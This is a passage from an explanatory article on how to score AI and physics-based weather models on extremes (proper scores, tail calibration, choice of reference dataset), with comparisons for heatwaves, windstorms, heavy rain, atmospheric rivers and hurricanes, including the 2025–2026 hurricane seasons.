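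Scoring only the hot days also does not favour a forecast merely for being sharp. Suppose a third forecaster picks a temperature at random from the correct distribution, as one member of an ideal ensemble would. On the days above 34 °C its RMSE is 5.2 °C, worse than the 4.8 °C of the conditional mean, because the random pick adds scatter without adding information about which days will be hot. This complicates Wessel and colleagues' explanation for the good results of HRES on records, which is that a single simulation does not shrink towards the average. They report that HRES was warmer than the IFS ensemble average in more than 80% of heat records, whereas a random member of an ideal ensemble would be warmer in only about half. HRES must therefore have differed systematically from the ensemble, perhaps because it ran on a finer grid at the time.

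### Proper scores

A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they believe. For a yes-or-no event, such as a broken record, the usual choice is the Brier score:

BS = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

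If an event has probability q and the forecast gives it probability p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is lowest when p = q. If a researcher scores only the days when the event happened, the score for each day is (1 − p)², and the best strategy is to forecast 100% every day.

In the temperature example, an honest forecaster gives a 2.3% chance of passing 34 °C. An exaggerator who centres the same distribution on 34.75 °C gives 65%. The exaggerator has the better (lower) Brier score on the hot days alone, 0.13 against 0.96, but the honest forecaster has the better score over all days, 0.022 against 0.41.

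A forecaster who says 0% every day would score 0.023, almost as well as the honest one. Differences between Brier scores for rare events are often this small in absolute terms, so researchers usually report skill, the percentage by which a model improves on a reference forecast:

skill = 100 × (1 − model's score / reference score)

Historical frequencies are a poor reference for forecasts of records because they give any new record a probability of zero. Van Velthoven and colleagues use the IFS ensemble as the reference instead. A machine-learning model's skill can then rise at higher thresholds because the IFS ensemble gets worse, even if the model does not improve.

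The Brier score ignores how far the temperature went past the threshold. The continuous ranked probability score includes this by adding up Brier scores over all possible thresholds z:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the actual outcome y was z or less, and 0 otherwise. CRPS has the same unit as the forecast variable. For a forecast of a single value, it equals the absolute error.

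The threshold-weighted CRPS is the same integral taken only from a threshold u upwards:

twCRPS = ∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

For cold records, the integral covers values below the threshold u instead. The score stays proper because the researcher fixes u from historical data without looking at the outcome and scores every day, including days without a record.

Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate this with a place where the record is 40 °C and the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The forecast probability of a new record is therefore 84%. The table gives the scores for two possible outcomes.

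| Outcome | Brier score | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 °C, a record | 0.025 | 1.453 °C | 1.446 °C |
| 38 °C, no record | 0.708 | 2.437 °C | 0.595 °C |

If the observed temperature is 43 °C, the Brier score is close to perfect, although the forecast was centred 2 °C too low. The threshold-weighted CRPS penalises that error almost in full. If the observed temperature is 38 °C, it penalises only the false alarm, and the penalty would be the same for any outcome up to 40 °C. It gives the same score to two forecasts that differ only in the probabilities they assign to temperatures below the record, so researchers also report the ordinary CRPS.

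A good threshold-weighted score can come from better forecasts of records or from fewer false alarms. To find out which, Van Velthoven and colleagues split the score into days with and without a record. For WeatherNext 2's two-day heat forecasts, about 99% of the improvement over the IFS ensemble came from cases without a record. Avoiding false alarms is a useful skill, since people stop responding to warnings that are usually wrong. But a reader who saw only the total could easily conclude that the model was much better at forecasting the records themselves.

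### Tail calibration

Proper scores show which of two forecasts is better, but the better one may still give misleading probabilities. Tail calibration measures whether users can rely on the forecast probabilities of extreme events without correcting them. Under the definition Wessel and colleagues use, extremes must occur as often as forecast, and when they occur, their severity must match the forecast distribution.

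To check severity, they look at the part of each forecast distribution that lies beyond the threshold and find where the outcome falls within it:

[F(y) − F(u)] / [1 − F(u)]

In the example above, an outcome of 43 °C gives 0.97, because the forecast gave a 97% chance that a record, if one occurred, would be below 43 °C. One such value is no cause for concern, but over many records the values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster near 1 would mean that the model regularly underestimates how severe records will be.

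Researchers check whether a model forecasts rare events at the right frequency by comparing the number of forecast events with the number observed. Van Velthoven and colleagues divide forecast by observed events, so a value above 1 means too many forecasts. Wessel and colleagues use the inverse, so a value above 1 means too few. They report 1.48 for the IFS ensemble's forecasts of heat records three days ahead, which is 0.68 in Van Velthoven and colleagues' convention.

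The two studies still disagree after the ratios are converted. For heat at least two standard deviations beyond the old record, Van Velthoven and colleagues find that the IFS ensemble forecast about eight times too many events at a lead time of two days. They used a higher threshold, a coarser grid and a different verification reference, and only 28 combinations of grid cell and time passed the threshold. Their figure is therefore weak evidence of how the IFS ensemble forecasts ordinary records.

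Even a ratio of 1 is weak evidence, because too many forecasts in one region can cancel out too few in another. Forecasting the long-term frequency of records every day would also give a ratio near 1, but those forecasts would be useless for deciding when to issue a warning.

### Scoring single forecasts

Deterministic models give no probabilities, so researchers need another way to score them on extremes. Robert Taggart proposed one option in 2022, a squared error that counts only beyond a threshold. Let x be the forecast and y the outcome, both measured from the threshold.

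| Case | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Hit: both above the threshold | (x − y)² |
| Miss: only the outcome above | y² |
| False alarm: only the forecast above | x² − 2xy |
| Both below | 0 |

With a threshold of 40 °C, a forecast of 39 °C gets a penalty of 1 point if the temperature turns out to be 41 °C, while a forecast of 41 °C gets 3 points if it turns out to be 39 °C, although both are wrong by 2 °C. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that the penalties differ because the score is still designed for forecasts of the mean. The 3-to-1 ratio does not reflect the practical consequences of misses and false alarms. For a heat-health service, missing a heatwave may well be worse than a false alarm.

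Different scores ranked the same 2022 forecasts differently. HRES missed 47% of heat records, while Microsoft's Aurora missed 73%. But 65% of the heat records that HRES forecast did not happen, compared with 29% for Aurora. Scoring only the observed records favours HRES because it leaves out false alarms. Taggart's score penalises false alarms heavily and favours Aurora. Neither result shows which model's forecasts contain more useful information about coming records.

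In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) proposed the potential CRPS to measure that information. They convert each model's single forecasts into probabilities by the same statistical method and then compute the CRPS of the result. The method requires only that a higher forecast never lowers the probability of high outcomes. Of the conversions that meet this condition, it uses the one with the lowest CRPS.

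Suppose a model forecasts winds of 12, 14, 16 and 18 m/s on four days, and the actual wind exceeds 25 m/s on the second and fourth.

| Forecast | Wind passed 25 m/s? | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | no | 0 |
| 14 m/s | yes | 0.5 |
| 16 m/s | no | 0.5 |
| 18 m/s | yes | 1 |

The second and third days are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and gives both the average. Repeating this for every wind speed produces a full distribution for each forecast. The model never forecast a wind above 18 m/s, but its forecasts contained some information about when the wind would pass 25 m/s, which a forecaster who knew the model's tendencies could have used.

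The potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecasts, so adding 5 m/s to each or halving them all would not change it. Gneiting and colleagues tested this with 10,000 simulated outcomes and several forecasts based on the same information. The RMSE was 7.58 for the conditional mean and 12.46 for the value that outcomes had a 90% chance of staying below, but both had a potential CRPS of 3.52. The measure therefore removes most of the advantage or disadvantage that a model gets from its training loss. It also does not penalize real faults, such as consistently making storms too weak.

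Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, extended the method to extremes with the threshold-weighted CRPS. When records differed from month to month, they first subtracted the relevant record from each forecast and outcome.

The main limitation is that the conversion uses the same outcomes that are then used to score the forecasts. In the wind example, the method assigns a probability of 1 to a forecast of 18 m/s based on one day. Real evaluations use about 700 forecasts for each place and lead time, but many places have few records or none in that sample. When Biegert, Allen and colleagues fitted the conversion to 2018–2019 and applied it to 2020, HRES and Pangu-Weather mostly kept their ranking at the 1st and 99th percentiles. The gap between potential and achieved scores generally widened at more extreme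 thresholds.

The method fails when it has to forecast records in new data, because it can assign probability only to values in the data used for fitting. If those data belong to the archive that defines the record, the forecast probability of breaking the record is zero for every model, so all models receive the same score. A potential score for records indicates that a model's forecasts contain useful information, but a weather service would need a different method to turn that information into warnings.

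### Uncertainty about the truth

All these scores depend on whether a record occurred, and the two standard verification references, ERA5 and HRES-fc0, often differ on this. Wessel and colleagues applied the same historical thresholds to both references over land in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat, each a combination of grid cell and time, and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818. Only 317,268 cases were in both, about half of the ERA5 records and 40% of the HRES-fc0 records, although many of the others fell on similar days or in nearby cells.

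Part of the disagreement arises because HRES-fc0 has a finer grid, which represents mountains and coasts in more detail, and comes from a newer version of the IFS. Because the historical records come from ERA5, any consistent difference between the two datasets effectively moves the threshold. If HRES-fc0 is usually 1 °C warmer at some location, it will show records there even in unexceptional weather.

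HRES-fc0 sometimes contains fewer heat records than ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a coarser grid of 1.5° (about 170 km at the equator) and a longer historical period, and counted 5,129 records over land in ERA5 and 3,514 in HRES-fc0. They found that the highest monthly temperatures over tropical land were generally lower in HRES-fc0. The March 2022 heatwave in India and Pakistan is clear in ERA5 but appears weak in HRES-fc0.

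The choice of reference dataset can reverse a ranking even when the events stay the same. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured the errors of two-day forecasts on the heat records that ERA5 showed in 2020. GraphCast had the lower RMSE against ERA5 (1.42 °C, versus 2.27 °C for HRES), but HRES had the lower RMSE against HRES-fc0 (0.87 °C, versus 1.40 °C for GraphCast). Each model beat the other when the reference was the dataset from which its own forecasts had started. Van Velthoven and colleagues recommend that researchers state separately which dataset they use to set the historical record, which to identify the new events, and which to measure the errors.

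The same problem affects probabilistic models. When a record appears only in HRES-fc0, a model that gave it a high probability is rewarded when scored against HRES-fc0 but penalized for a false alarm when scored against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues tried to account for this with a corrected Brier score, which takes one dataset as the truth and uses how often the datasets disagree to estimate how a forecast would have scored against it. The correction treats the disagreement as random, although some of it follows a clear pattern, for example over mountains.

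Forecasts can also be checked against weather stations, which avoids choosing between the two datasets. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations, comparing each with the forecast at the nearest land grid cell within 30 km. They defined records from each station's own measurements for 1979–2017. The stations are not fully independent, because ERA5 and HRES-fc0 both assimilate their data, but GenCast and WeatherNext 2 were not trained on them directly.

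Records are also harder to forecast at stations, because a thermometer measures one spot and a forecast describes a whole grid cell. A thermometer in a sheltered valley can reach a record that no forecast for the wider area would show. About half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the GenCast or WeatherNext 2 ensemble, compared with 9–21% of the records in HRES-fc0. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the IFS ensemble's against HRES-fc0, but only 10% better at stations. Wessel and colleagues suggest comparing the models again after statistically correcting their forecasts at each station.

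## How well do they forecast heatwaves, storms, heavy rain and hurricanes?

Machine-learning models usually predict the place and timing of extremes like those in their training data better than physics-based models do, but they often underestimate their strength. Messori and colleagues found this pattern for most of the weather they covered. Of the 73 studies they reviewed, 43 tested machine-learning models on their own, and the rest mainly tested hybrids that combine them with physics-based models. Few studies covered probabilistic models, and those were often written by the models' developers.

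### Heat and cold

Machine-learning models have some of their best results on temperature. When GraphCast's developers tested it against HRES on extreme heat and cold, GraphCast had higher recall (the share of actual extremes that a model forecasts) and higher precision (the share of forecast extremes that occur) at most lead times. In a later test under near-operational conditions, Pangu-Weather matched HRES on European winter cold and was significantly better on summer temperatures between the 75th and 90th percentiles. That range covers warm days more than dangerous heat, since one summer day in four is above the 75th percentile.

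Olivetti and Messori (2024) compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES on the tails of the temperature and wind distributions. The machine-learning models had lower errors than HRES at short lead times but higher errors after five to seven days, as expected if their forecasts become smoother with lead time. They beat HRES on temperature extremes in the tropics but did worse at higher latitudes and on the eastern sides of ocean basins.

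Messori and colleagues suggest that the training weights may partly explain this difference. Developers weight each grid cell by latitude, so a cell at 60° counts half as much as one at the equator. The weights are probably not the whole explanation, because they only reflect the cells' areas, so every square kilometre counts equally. Temperatures also vary more from day to day outside the tropics, so smoothing removes more of the variation there.

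In a 2025 follow-up, Olivetti and Messori found that AIFS forecast temperature and wind extremes more accurately than HRES at many locations, but HRES had lower errors at many points on land, especially at longer lead times. Because oceans cover about 70% of the globe, a model can be more accurate across most of the map but less accurate in many places where people live.

Studies of single events often disagree. One team found that for the February 2021 cold wave in Texas, Microsoft's Aurora matched GFS, the main US physics-based model, one day ahead but was clearly worse by day seven. Another team found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES, a European physics-based model, at several lead times for the same event. The teams tested different models against different baselines, and one event can't show which result is typical.

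Probabilistic models have done well in the few tests available. GenCast had better Brier scores than the IFS ensemble for extreme heat, cold and wind. Another option, which takes less computing, is to run a deterministic model many times from slightly different starting states. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with 50 forecasts each from GraphCast, FuXi and SFNO, both worldwide and on two disasters of August 2022, a heatwave in China and floods in Pakistan.

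These improvised ensembles came closer to the IFS ensemble and AIFS ENS but did not match them. A likely reason is that altering the starting state does not change how the network was trained, so each of the 50 forecasts is still too smooth. Simple random noise worked about as well as methods that search for the fastest-growing errors, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of noise. The models captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rain.

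### Misses and false alarms

Two models that are about equally accurate on extremes can still suit different users. A 2026 study cited by Messori and colleagues estimated the economic value of AIFS and HRES forecasts of extreme temperature and wind. HRES was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the possible loss, because it correctly forecast more of the extremes, while AIFS was more valuable where protection is expensive, because it raised fewer false alarms.

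Suppose protecting an orchard from frost costs C, and a frost causes a loss of L if the orchard is unprotected. In a hypothetical season with ten frosts, one model forecasts eight of them and raises eight false alarms, while another forecasts six and raises two false alarms.

| | Frosts forecast | False alarms | Frosts missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 8 | 8 | 2 | 16C + 2L |
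| Second model | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8C + 4L |

The first model is the better choice when the cost of protection, C, is less than a quarter of the loss, L. If protection costs 1 and the loss is 10, the total is 36 with the first model and 48 with the second. If protection costs 4, the totals are 84 and 72. A user of the second model could also protect the orchard at a slightly higher forecast temperature, which would catch more frosts but cause more false alarms. So part of the difference between AIFS and HRES may come from where users set the threshold.

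### Storm Ciarán and other windstorms

Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in early November 2023 and killed sixteen people, became an early test case for machine-learning models. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues, 2024) compared physics-based forecasts of the storm with those of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and two versions of Nvidia's FourCastNet.

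All four machine-learning models reproduced the storm's large-scale structure, including the shape of its warm sector, the position of its main cloud mass and its position relative to the jet stream, which drove its rapid growth. However, all four underestimated the peak winds, so a forecaster who relied on them would have warned the right places but predicted too weak a storm. None captured the sharp temperature contrast along the front that curled around the storm's centre, a region where such storms often produce their most damaging winds.

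The weakness extends beyond Ciarán and those four models. Dacre (2026) reports that machine-learning models predict the tracks of mid-latitude cyclones about as well as physics-based models but underestimate their intensity, particularly how low the pressure falls and how strong the winds get.

A finer grid helps only partly with forecasting strong winds. Bris, a machine-learning model with a finer grid over the Nordic region, beat the IFS on strong winds over Norway. But it did worse on the strongest winds than MEPS, a high-resolution physics-based model for the same region, and it missed the strongest winds near the centre of the windstorm Poly.

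Messori and colleagues cite a study of damaging winter storms on the US East Coast in which machine-learning models had average errors (measured by RMSE) up to 20–30% lower than those of physics-based models. Over the South China Sea, Pangu-Weather had a lower RMSE for wind than ECMWF's physics-based model, but it made the fast air currents near the surface too weak and too small. ECMWF's model made them too strong, and combining the two forecasts helped offset these errors.

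### Heavy rain

Results for heavy rain are more mixed than those for temperature, and they come mostly from regional studies of deterministic models. In Bangladesh, GraphCast had the lowest RMSE and the highest correlation with observed rainfall one to three days ahead. On extreme rain, however, it raised more false alarms than ECMWF's physics-based model and GFS, and it had a lower critical success index. This index is the number of correctly forecast events divided by the number of events that were forecast, observed or both:

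CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Over China, AIFS had a lower overall RMSE than the IFS when forecasting rain one to five days ahead, but which model did better on extreme rain depended on the score used.

The South Asian monsoon is a demanding test because India receives up to 80% of its annual rain in one season. *MAUSAM* compared seven machine-learning models with measurements from 458 Indian weather stations. The models' temperature and wind errors were 15–45% larger when checked against the stations than against ERA5, partly because a station measures only one spot and partly because the models were trained on ERA5.

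*MAUSAM* compared rain forecasts from GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast with measurements from India's rain gauges. One day ahead, all three followed the national average closely through the season. They did less well in individual states, and none predicted the extreme rain that gauges in Kerala recorded at the end of July 2022. In the 2024 season, the models predicted too much weak rain and too little moderate and heavy rain.

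In all four regions studied that season, GraphCast had the lowest average errors one day ahead but notably underestimated the extremes. AIFS came closest to the extremes that the gauges measured. The model with the lowest average error was therefore not the best choice for flood warnings.

Smoothing can't be the only cause, because GenCast has the same problem even though its forecasts are sharp. The rainfall distributions of all three models closely resemble that of ERA5, which uses no rainfall measurements from India. The models were trained on ERA5 and probably learned part of the error from it.

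Models that add fine detail tend to do better. FuXi-Extreme uses diffusion to sharpen FuXi's forecasts near the surface, and in global tests it beat both FuXi and HRES on extreme rain, wind and temperature. Another model refined FuXi's rain forecasts to 1 km resolution and beat HRES over China, although both underestimated the most intense rain.

Hybrid systems can also improve rain forecasts. In the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of rain above 400 mm up to three days ahead when GFS supplied the weather at the edges of its region, and up to 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather did. This is one flood, but it fits the view that machine-learning models are weak at forecasting the rain itself, not the weather patterns that bring it.

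### Atmospheric rivers

Atmospheric rivers are long, narrow bands of moist air that carry water vapour out of the tropics and cause much of the heavy rain on western coasts such as California's. Meteorologists measure them by integrated vapour transport (IVT), the mass of water vapour that crosses a line one metre wide each second, added up over the height of the atmosphere:

IVT = (1/g) | ∫ q **v** dp |

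Here q is the share of water vapour in the air, **v** the horizontal wind, p the pressure and g the acceleration due to gravity.

Machine-learning models generally match or beat physics-based models on grid-point error in integrated vapor transport (IVT), and they place atmospheric rivers more accurately. But studies that identify each river as an object find that the models' rivers are too small, too weak and too smooth. Along the US West Coast, the physics-based model HRES detected atmospheric rivers better than five machine-learning models in the first four days of the forecast. Aurora had some of the lowest errors on individual variables but was the worst of the five at detecting rivers.

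Smoothing can produce both results at once. Suppose IVT peaks at 500 units in the middle of a river and falls evenly to zero 500 km away on each side. A detection program with a threshold of 250 measures the river as 500 km wide. If a forecast spreads the same total transport more widely, so that the peak is 300, the measured width falls to about 280 km. If the peak drops to 240, the program detects no river, although the forecast still has the right amount of moisture in roughly the right place.

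Messori and colleagues caution that researchers designed many of the detection programs for physics-based forecasts and reanalyses, so the programs may work less well on machine-learning forecasts. A program with a fixed threshold also records a complete miss when a forecast event falls modestly short of it. That matters for a warning system that uses the same threshold, but less for a forecaster who looks at the map.

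### Why a hurricane's path is easier to forecast than its strength

"Hurricane" and "typhoon" are regional names for strong tropical cyclones. Forecasters predict a storm's track (the path of its centre) and its intensity (usually its highest sustained wind speed, measured in knots). One knot is about 0.5 m/s.

A hurricane's track depends mainly on large-scale winds, which machine-learning models predict very well. Its intensity depends much more on its core, where the strongest winds blow in a ring that may be only a few tens of kilometres across. Small changes there can make a storm strengthen within hours.

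The usual grid for these models, about 28 km, can't properly represent a compact hurricane core. In one idealised storm, the wind rises steadily from zero at the centre to 70 m/s 20 km out, then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the distance. Averaged over the 28 km around the peak, the wind is only 53 m/s, so even a perfect forecast of that average would understate the peak by about a quarter. ERA5, on a similar grid, has the same weakness.

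Messori and colleagues report that in early tests, GraphCast, GenCast, FuXi and Aurora generally beat physics-based or official forecasts of hurricane tracks. But FuXi's intensity forecasts were less accurate than those of HRES, a physics-based model, when judged against the "best track", the record that experts compile after a storm from all available observations. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three machine-learning models matched the physics-based GFS on the track but, unlike GFS, underestimated the low-level winds and how far the central pressure fell.

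*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tested the newer probabilistic models on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. It measured how much probability each ensemble gave to the area where the storm went, rather than scoring only the average forecast position. For 2021–2023, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the IFS ensemble on 68% of the storms scored. For 2025, a version further trained on HRES-fc0 beat the IFS ensemble on 78%, and WeatherNext 2 did so on about 90%.

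This score counts only ensemble members in which a tracking program found the storm, and for 2025 it left out 12 of 53 storms because too few members contained them. Including those storms would probably not help the IFS ensemble, because the program found the storm in 66% of its members on average, compared with 79% for WeatherNext 2. But the test included only cyclones that formed, so it could not penalise a model for false alarms.

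The machine-learning models GenCast and WeatherNext 2 had a larger advantage in CRPS over the IFS ensemble around cyclones than they did worldwide. However, both models underestimated peak winds relative to HRES-fc0, while the IFS ensemble stayed within 10%. WeatherNext 2 located the strongest winds more accurately than GenCast did, but its error in their strength was similar.

### Training a model to forecast intensity

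The grid is only part of the reason that forecast storms are too weak. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compared versions of a machine-learning model trained in different ways. Further training on several steps in a row, the method used for the operational AIFS, made the tracks much more accurate but left the storms far too weak, and the intensity forecasts were worse than the IFS's. Further training without the multi-step part kept most of the improvement in tracks and made the storms much less underpowered. That version forecast intensity as well as the IFS, and better at lead times beyond 36 hours.

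Developers can also correct the forecasts afterwards. In 2025, AIFS forecast winds in tropical cyclones that were on average almost 29 knots too low. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained a second machine-learning system to predict this error. It calculates a correction from the track and strength that AIFS forecasts for a storm and from the surrounding wind, temperature and humidity. They trained it on storms from 2016 to 2024 and kept those from 2025 for testing.

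The correction reduced the average bias to about −2 knots and the average size of the error by a factor of three, to around 11 knots. It uses no satellite images or other new observations of the storm, so the uncorrected forecasts must have contained much of the information needed to predict intensity, even though the winds they predicted were far too weak.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a close relative of WeatherNext 2. Its developers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data together with IBTrACS, an international archive of best tracks that covers almost 5,000 storms. At each step, the model predicts both the global weather and the track, intensity and wind structure of each cyclone. Because it learns observed intensity from the archive, it doesn't have to derive a storm's peak wind from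 the weak winds on a 28 km map.

Google DeepMind tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024 and found that it gained more than a day of lead time on track, intensity and wind structure. Its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company says an improvement of this size would normally take about a decade.

The result surprised specialists, who had assumed that accurate intensity forecasts need a very fine grid. Even a smaller version of WeatherNext 2 with a 111 km grid does well, and Google DeepMind calls the reason an open research question. Part of the reason may be that much of a storm's development can be predicted from the conditions around it. Forecasters have long used statistical models that estimate intensity from large-scale conditions without simulating the storm's core, and these models have limited but real skill.

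### The 2025 season

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, and checks them against the best tracks after each season. It first used AI models in real time in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with the main models on the same set of cases, so missing forecasts for a difficult storm don't improve a model's score.

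Most global models finish running too late to be used in the current forecast. The NHC therefore takes a model's previous run, usually 6 or 12 hours old, and shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength. The tables give the average errors of these adjusted forecasts. HCCA blends several models and corrects them based on their past performance, and HAFS-A is a high-resolution physics-based hurricane model. The no-skill baseline uses only the storm's recent behaviour and historical averages.

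Average track error in 2025, in kilometres:

| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | E. Pacific, 1 day | E. Pacific, 3 days | E. Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 49 | 123 | 321 | 51 | 84 | 162 |
| NHC official | 58 | 151 | 312 | 51 | 97 | 207 |
| HCCA blend | 58 | 162 | 301 | 49 | 106 | 225 |
| ECMWF's IFS | 70 | 190 | 323 | 65 | 131 | 252 |
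| GFS | 85 | 238 | 671 | 56 | 145 | 295 |
| No-skill baseline | 164 | 544 | 794 | 133 | 428 | 748 |

Average intensity error in 2025, in knots:

| Forecast | Atlantic, 1 day | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | E. Pacific, 1 day | E. Pacific, 3 days | E. Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| NHC official | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
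| HCCA blend | 9.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 14.1 |
| HAFS-A | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| ECMWF's IFS | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| No-skill baseline | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 24.3 |

DeepMind's three-day track error in the Atlantic was 18% smaller than the National Hurricane Center's, but its five-day error was slightly larger. In the eastern Pacific, the two had equal errors at one day, but DeepMind's then became smaller, by 27% at four days. Overall, no other single model was nearly as accurate on track.

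DeepMind and the NHC forecast intensity about equally well in the Atlantic, but the NHC's human forecasters did better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. DeepMind's three-day error there was 23% larger than the NHC's, and HAFS-A also beat DeepMind at four and five days.

ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, also forecasts hurricanes that are too weak. Its intensity forecasts were barely better than the no-skill baseline in the Atlantic and worse than it in the eastern Pacific, even after the adjustment to each storm's current strength. A machine-learning model can therefore match the IFS on intensity and still have little or no skill. The models that did well had either a fine grid around the storm or some way to learn from observed intensities.

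These comparisons rest on few storms. DeepMind's model became available only after two Atlantic and five eastern Pacific storms had passed, and the five-day averages come from 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Many of these forecasts concern the same storm, because the NHC issues one every six hours. NHC forecasters could also consult the DeepMind model, so the errors in their official forecasts do not show how well they would have done without it.

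Intensity was unusually hard to predict in the Atlantic that year. Three of the five hurricanes reached Category 5, the top of the scale, and Cangialosi and colleagues count 23 episodes of rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. At lead times of 60 hours or more, the NHC's intensity errors were 40–50% larger than in the previous five years. The errors of the no-skill baseline rose even more, which suggests that the storms were harder to forecast rather than that the forecasting was worse.

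Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. NOAA, the parent agency of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), rated Google DeepMind's track forecasts as comparable to or slightly better than the NHC's official ones and considerably better than those of any other single model. Five days before landfall, the NHC predicted that Melissa would strengthen rapidly to Category 4. Google DeepMind credits its model with helping the NHC forecast the rapid intensification.

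Most models are weakest at forecasting rapid intensification. Maier-Gerber and colleagues found that the uncorrected AIFS forecasts had an intensity error of about 70 knots in such cases during 2025. Their correction reduced the error to about 23 knots, which is comparable to that of the leading AI forecasts and close to that of the official ones where they could compare them. This is still about twice the typical error for all storms, and every system they examined underestimated the peak of some rapidly strengthening storms.

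### The 2026 season so far

In preliminary figures for 2026, DeepMind again ranked first for track accuracy, with lower errors than every other publicly available model. At five days, its track errors were up to 30% lower than the NHC's. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) presents these figures, which James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September.

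DeepMind's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the NHC's, but the HCCA blend was more accurate than both. The track results were consistent across the two seasons, and DeepMind did not clearly outperform human forecasters on intensity in either season.

Average errors also don't show how much a forecast changes from one run to the next. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the western islands of Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much lower track errors than the NHC or any other model, but its early forecasts changed far more between runs than the official ones. The NHC deliberately changes its forecasts gradually, even though this makes them somewhat less accurate, because people find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing.

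Machine-learning models differ widely in how well they forecast hurricanes, and a model that predicts tracks well may still predict intensity poorly. In 2025, ECMWF's AIFS showed promise on tracks, but Lowry describes its intensity forecasts as worse than a simple historical average. ECMWF's correction had not yet reached the AIFS ensemble in the 2026 season, so Lowry warned readers to expect its forecast hurricanes to be too weak.

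These differences appeared in forecasts of Hurricane Isaias, which came ashore at Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, as a Category 2 storm in October 2026. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports an analysis by HurriLab, a weather technology company, which scored each ensemble's track forecasts with the energy score, the equivalent of CRPS for positions on a map. The score is the average distance between the forecast positions and the real one, minus half the average distance between the forecast positions themselves.

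The current versions of DeepMind's ensemble all performed similarly and were the most accurate. The AI ensembles of ECMWF and the US weather service came next, and the same two organisations' physics-based ensembles were well behind. The physics-based ensembles had track errors more than double the five-year average. They favoured a weaker, slower storm that would land farther west, and they predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late. DeepMind's ensemble predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead.

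HurriLab is not fully independent, because its founder, Wallace Hogsett, led the NHC's introduction of AI models and co-wrote the paper presenting DeepMind's cyclone model. However, the NHC's director, Michael Brennan, gave a similar account of the track forecasts in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). Brennan added that DeepMind's model had predicted the strength of Isaias less accurately than the NHC's own forecast, which blended several models.

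## Which models forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better?

Record-breaking weather is a harder test than most of the heatwaves and storms discussed so far, because the historical record has nothing as extreme for that place and time of year. Physics-based forecasts were usually more accurate when researchers compared single forecasts of the records that occurred. Machine-learning models mostly did better on heat and cold when researchers compared ensembles and also counted false alarms, but the results for wind were mixed.

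### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021

The first evidence came from single events. A 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States and western Canada broke local temperature records by up to 5 °C, according to *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) tested GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES on this heatwave.

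According to Messori and colleagues' summary, the three models were about equally accurate at individual locations, but HRES had smaller errors over the region and period as a whole. HRES was better at short lead times, an advantage it did not have in ordinary summers. Pasche and colleagues took this as a sign that the machine-learning models extrapolate poorly. However, HRES forecast the sharp fall in temperature after the peak less accurately than both machine-learning models.

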